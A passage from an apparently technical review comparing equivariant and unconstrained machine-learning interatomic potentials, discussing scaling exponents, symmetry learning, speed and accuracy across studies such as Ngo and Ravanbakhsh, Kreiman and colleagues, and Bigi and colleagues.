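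The constraint could also make the rotation-averaged error worse. The best way to find out is to train the same network with and without it, as Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) did in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*. Their method makes an ordinary network exactly equivariant by giving each atom its own set of coordinate axes, which turn with the molecule. They compared this with the same kind of network trained on randomly rotated molecules. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was more accurate with little data. This is surprising because people usually expect built-in symmetry to help most when data are scarce. It also suggests that the advantage can be in how quickly a model improves, which can't be seen by measuring equivariance error in one trained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh likewise found that equivariant models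 kept pulling ahead of augmented ones as compute grew, even with a small, repeated training set.

In Adly's toy problem, by contrast, imperfect symmetry explains the entire gap. The augmented network failed to reach 80% accuracy for most values of n, but when Adly averaged its predictions over the n rotations at test time, it matched the equivariant network exactly, because averaging makes the two networks the same calculation. Adly's augmented network was trained only to make its average over the rotated copies correct, so nothing in training required it to be correct on a single copy. Adly notes that the equivalence doesn't extend to networks whose internal layers are equivariant.

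### Which symmetries are hard to learn?

How easily a network learns a symmetry depends on what it has to predict. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, studied PET, an unconstrained transformer-based network for atomistic simulation. After 2,000 epochs with random rotations, the equivariance error was typically 10% of the size of the total error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. These figures compare the sizes of errors, whereas the much lower figures of Shen and colleagues compare their squares. In the example with the force of 10, comparing sizes gives 14%, although the equivariance error is only 2% of the loss.

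PET learned simple kinds of symmetry first. For about the first 20 epochs, its outputs, even its force predictions, behaved mostly like scalars, which don't change under rotation. The force predictions then quickly began to behave like vectors. One part of the stress, which transforms in a more complicated way than a vector, appeared only after about 200 epochs.

Domina and colleagues then trained PET on two harder targets. One was a pseudoscalar, a number that stays the same when a molecule is rotated but changes sign when the molecule is reflected. PET made no progress for about 120 epochs and then improved rapidly. PET has to combine at least three vectors to build a pseudoscalar, and its internal features initially had almost no pseudoscalar component.

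The other target was a part of the electron density that varies very finely with direction. PET did not learn it in 2,000 epochs and ended up predicting zero everywhere. Its equivariance error fell as its predictions approached zero, because zero stays zero under any rotation. A low equivariance error is therefore evidence that a network has learned something useful only if its total error is also low.

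Domina and colleagues fixed this without making the network equivariant. PET normally takes the distances and directions between atoms as input. They replaced these with solid spherical harmonics, which are functions that describe direction in finer detail. The network learned the target with functions up to order 4 or 8, but not with functions up to order 2.

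## Do molecular models show the same pattern?

On molecules, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute instead of staying roughly constant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each of their neural interatomic potentials for one pass through 34 million electrically neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of quantum-mechanical calculations.

The comparison covers four message-passing architectures, in which each atom repeatedly gathers information from the atoms around it. The unconstrained network receives the displacement between two atoms as three plain numbers. The other three respect rotational symmetry but describe the geometry differently.

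| Architecture | Geometric features | Compute exponent | Fall in loss with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | raw displacements | 0.142 | 2.7-fold |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 3.3-fold |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 5.8-fold |
| eSEN | functions that describe direction in finer detail than vectors, up to order 4 | 0.403 | 16-fold |

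The last column is 1,000 raised to the exponent. The 95% intervals for the four exponents don't overlap. A second fitting method, which starts from separate laws for model size and data, gave the same order.

The difference in compute is already large at the scale of these experiments. The largest unconstrained network, with 79 million parameters, uses about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ nominal FLOPs in one pass over the data. The fitted laws predict that eSEN reaches the same loss with about 4 × 10¹⁵, a compute multiplier of roughly 100. The multiplier is 7 when eSEN uses 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

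Nominal FLOPs can make a network look more efficient than it is if it uses the hardware poorly, as GATr did in the rigid-body study. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also fitted scaling laws to training time in GPU-hours, using identical GPUs for every run. The slopes were in the same order as with FLOPs. When they trained eSEN and the unconstrained network on a more varied set of 4 million structures, including metal complexes and biomolecules, a large gap between the two remained.

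They then tried three cheaper ways of giving the unconstrained network the symmetry, and none of them made its loss fall faster with scale:

- **Data augmentation.** They trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 epochs. Without random rotations the network eventually overfitted and departed from its power law. With them it returned to an exponent of about 0.14, the same as with fresh data.
- **A symmetry loss.** This adds a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The compute exponent stayed the same, but each training step cost six times as much. By the fitted exponent, that means a loss about 29% higher at the same budget.
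- **Averaging at test time.** Averaging the predictions over 32 rotations barely lowered the loss, and it left the exponent for model size unchanged.

Shen and colleagues left open whether equivariant networks gain mainly by avoiding equivariance error, and the averaging result helps to answer this. Averaging removed most of that error but barely helped, so most of eSEN's lead must come from better rotation-averaged predictions.

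### Why did these lines diverge when GATr's did not?

The compute exponent γ depends on the exponent for model size, α, and the exponent for data, β:

γ = αβ / (α + β)

In the molecular study, both exponents are higher for eSEN (α = 0.82, β = 0.75) than for the unconstrained network (0.28 and 0.31). In the rigid-body study, GATr had a much better data exponent than the baseline but a much worse size exponent, and the two differences roughly cancelled. If GATr had matched the baseline's size exponent, its compute exponent would have been about 0.41, almost the same as eSEN's. The studies therefore disagree largely because GATr gained so little from being made larger. If that is because its design is immature, a better equivariant transformer might have an advantage that grows with scale on rigid bodies too.

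The tasks also differ in which rotations a model has to learn. Every rigid-body scene was upright, so the baseline only had to learn rotations about the vertical axis. A molecule can appear in any orientation, so an unconstrained potential has to learn rotations about every axis.

Another difference is how finely the equivariant networks describe direction. The parts of GATr's multivectors behave only as scalars and vectors under rotation, so its closest match in the molecular study is EGNN. EGNN's exponent is only 0.031 above the unconstrained network's, and the confidence intervals in the rigid-body study are too wide to detect a difference that small. The larger gaps in the molecular study come from GemNet-OC and eSEN, and Brehmer and colleagues tested no similar network.

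GemNet-OC also weakens the claim that symmetry determines the slope. Its internal features are all invariant, yet it scales better than EGNN, which passes equivariant vectors. It has other advantages, though. Its messages depend on four atoms at once instead of two, and it uses up to 50 neighbours within 10 ångström, while the others use up to 30 within 6. The exponents of the three symmetric architectures range from 0.173 to 0.403, which is most of the spread in the table.

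Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe a higher order as a greater "degree" of equivariance, but it could equally be seen as a richer description of geometry. They found that raising eSEN's maximum order from 2 to 4 made its line steeper. This is their cleanest comparison, because the rest of the architecture stays the same. But eSEN respects rotations at either setting, so the improvement has to come from the richer features. They also point out that removing rotations lowers the dimension of the problem too little to explain why eSEN's exponent is nearly three times the unconstrained network's.

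The unconstrained network may also be a poor example of its kind. It has only five layers, compared with twelve in EGNN and eSEN, because adding more made it worse. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a plain transformer that took atom coordinates directly, but left it out because its learning curves flattened almost immediately. The steepest line, eSEN's, also covers only a narrow range of model sizes, from 0.4 to 3.7 million parameters, because larger models would not fit on a single graphics processor.

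### Can a plain transformer keep up?

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) did get a plain transformer to work on Open Molecules 2025. They used a standard language-model architecture that takes atom coordinates as input, with no list of which atoms are neighbours. The model first learned to predict positions, energies and forces as a sequence of tokens, then learned to predict the exact energies and forces. Both stages of training used random rotations of the molecules. The second stage was unstable, and Kreiman and colleagues found that it needed large batches and a carefully chosen limit on the size of the gradients. Differences like these may be why the other transformer failed.

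They trained a version with 1 billion parameters on 4 million structures and compared it with a small eSEN trained on the same data:

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 10²⁰ |
| Energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time to evaluate 100 atoms (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer is faster despite having over a hundred times as many parameters, because it suits graphics processors better. Its energy error is 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41% higher. The higher force error is a weakness in simulations, where forces determine how the atoms move.

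Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple extrapolation of the diverging lines. If the laws that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted held up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the unconstrained network's loss would be about 27 times eSEN's. The two studies measure error differently, but Kreiman and colleagues found nothing close to that gap. A well-trained transformer may scale much better than the unconstrained message-passing network, or an eSEN with 6 million parameters may have been too small to make good use of so much compute, or both. Either way, the exponent of 0.142 describes one network and shouldn't be taken as the exponent for unconstrained models in general.

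A near-tie at one budget doesn't show which model has the steeper line, because lines with different slopes can cross. In the molecular study, the fitted lines for GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at about 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and GemNet-OC has the lower loss below that budget and the higher loss above it. Kreiman and colleagues found that their transformer kept improving as a power law up to 1 billion parameters, but they didn't fit a power law for eSEN.

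### Do unconstrained potentials gain more from size?

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained small and large versions of PET on a benchmark with seven groups of molecular structures and compared them with eSEN models. PET is the unconstrained network whose learning of symmetry Domina and colleagues studied. Among the small models, eSEN had the lower force error on six of the seven groups. Among the large ones, PET had the lower force error on five and the lower energy error on all seven. On the PubChem group, PET's force error fell from 6.8 meV/Å for the small model to 3.5 for the large one, while eSEN's fell from 6.1 to 4.2.

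This is the opposite of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, since here the unconstrained model gained more from scale. But two sizes of each model are too few to fit a scaling law, and the increases in size may not have been comparable. PET went from 14 million to 190 million parameters. It also trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN, although Bigi and colleagues estimate from the models' running speeds that the total training compute was similar.

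On crystals, Bigi and colleagues tested a PET with 730 million parameters on Matbench Discovery, which measures how well a model picks out stable materials. PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925 on the main measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect. PET's error in predicting thermal conductivity was 0.119, and eSEN's was 0.170. PET's scores come from averaging its predictions over a set of rotations. Without averaging, its error in predicted atom positions rose from 0.060 to 0.070, while its thermal-conductivity error stayed the same. Bigi and colleagues conclude that unconstrained potentials can match the best equivariant ones in accuracy and speed, though they note that better software could change the comparison in favor of either kind.

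PET does have some symmetry built in, since shifting a molecule or relabelling its atoms does not change its predictions. Bigi and colleagues explain this choice by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. For an atom 4 ångström from the centre, about 20,000 rotated copies cover the possible directions at a spacing of 0.1 ångström. That is feasible, especially when a large dataset already contains similar structures in many orientations. But 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in 30! different orders, a number with 33 digits, so learning that symmetry by augmentation is infeasible. Rotation is therefore one of the easier symmetries to leave out of an architecture, and a model's success without it is little evidence that the others can be left out too.

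Bigi and colleagues also tested a different physical constraint, conservation of energy. A potential can calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, which guarantees that energy is conserved, or it can predict them directly as an extra output. Direct prediction is two to three times faster, but models that use it often did worse in practical calculations, even when their test errors were as good or better. PET's thermal-conductivity error, for example, rose from 0.119 to 0.197 with direct forces. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct prediction mainly as a first stage of training, followed by fine-tuning with energy-conserving forces.

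Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used direct forces throughout, and Kreiman and colleagues used them in their main comparison, so a lower test loss in either study may not mean an equally large improvement in a simulation.

### Does the answer depend on the task?

In 2025, Joshi had further reasons for thinking that interatomic potentials need equivariance more than diffusion models do. A simulation needs a smooth energy landscape, in which a small movement of the atoms causes a small change in energy, and Joshi thought equivariant features helped a network learn one. A diffusion model works mostly on noisy structures with no physical meaning. According to Joshi, it benefits more from many passes through the data, and a fast transformer can make more passes in the same time. AlphaFold 3 fits this account.

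Joshi recorded other researchers' objections to both halves of the argument. Tim Duignan of Orbital Materials, which develops an unconstrained potential called Orb, argued that a smooth energy landscape doesn't require equivariance. Joshi conceded that this may be right. The later results for PET support Duignan, because PET predicts thermal conductivity well, and thermal conductivity depends on how the energy curves around a stable structure.

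Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam pointed to diffusion experiments in which equivariant models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi replied that comparing models by FLOPs or training time would be more practical. The comparison of GATr with its baseline showed that the basis for comparison matters. Mark Neumann, also of Orbital Materials, added that the conclusion of a scaling study can depend on the dataset.

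The task also matters because some quantities have more complicated symmetries than energies and forces. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET to predict several of these quantities, including the electron density. Larger models were generally more accurate and closer to equivariant. But for the parts of the density that vary most finely with direction, the equivariance error fell only about as fast as the rest of the error. Even in the largest model, the equivariance error was at least half the size of the error that remained after averaging over rotations.

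Abbott and colleagues also cite a 2026 conference paper by Qu and colleagues for the claim that the benefit of built-in physical knowledge shrinks, or even reverses, as data and models grow. This claim is consistent with the bitter lesson and contradicts the trend that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reported.

### Are equivariant networks still slower?

The newest comparisons still favour unconstrained networks on speed and memory. Abbott and colleagues found that their smallest PET ran 1.7 times faster than a version of MACE, a widely used equivariant potential, with the same number of parameters, even though MACE used specialised code for its equivariant operations. For electron densities, their largest PET needed about a third as much compute per atom as the equivariant NequIP-L and could fit 14 times as many atoms on one graphics processor. It was also more accurate, but partly because it used a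 better training target. When both networks learned the original target, PET reached comparable accuracy only after extra fine-tuning.

Equivariant networks are getting faster too. Their slow step is the tensor product, which combines the directional features of neighbouring atoms. eSEN speeds it up by first rotating each pair of atoms onto a common axis, which makes most of the terms zero. *BranchIP* (Zichi, Harari and colleagues, 2026) instead skips tensor products that contribute little. It adds small networks that estimate, for each pair of atoms, whether another round of computation would noticeably change the predicted forces. If it wouldn't, that pair's contribution fades smoothly to zero, which preserves symmetry and conservation of energy. In tests on a platinum catalyst and a solid acid, BranchIP made simulations 1.6 to 2.4 times faster and cut memory use by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6,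 with a limited loss of accuracy.

Speedups like this make equivariant potentials more practical, but they don't change how quickly the loss falls with training compute. Zichi and colleagues start from a fully trained potential, so their method speeds up using the model rather than training it. Even a method that made every training step twice as fast would only shift the model's line sideways on a plot of loss against GPU-hours, without changing its slope.
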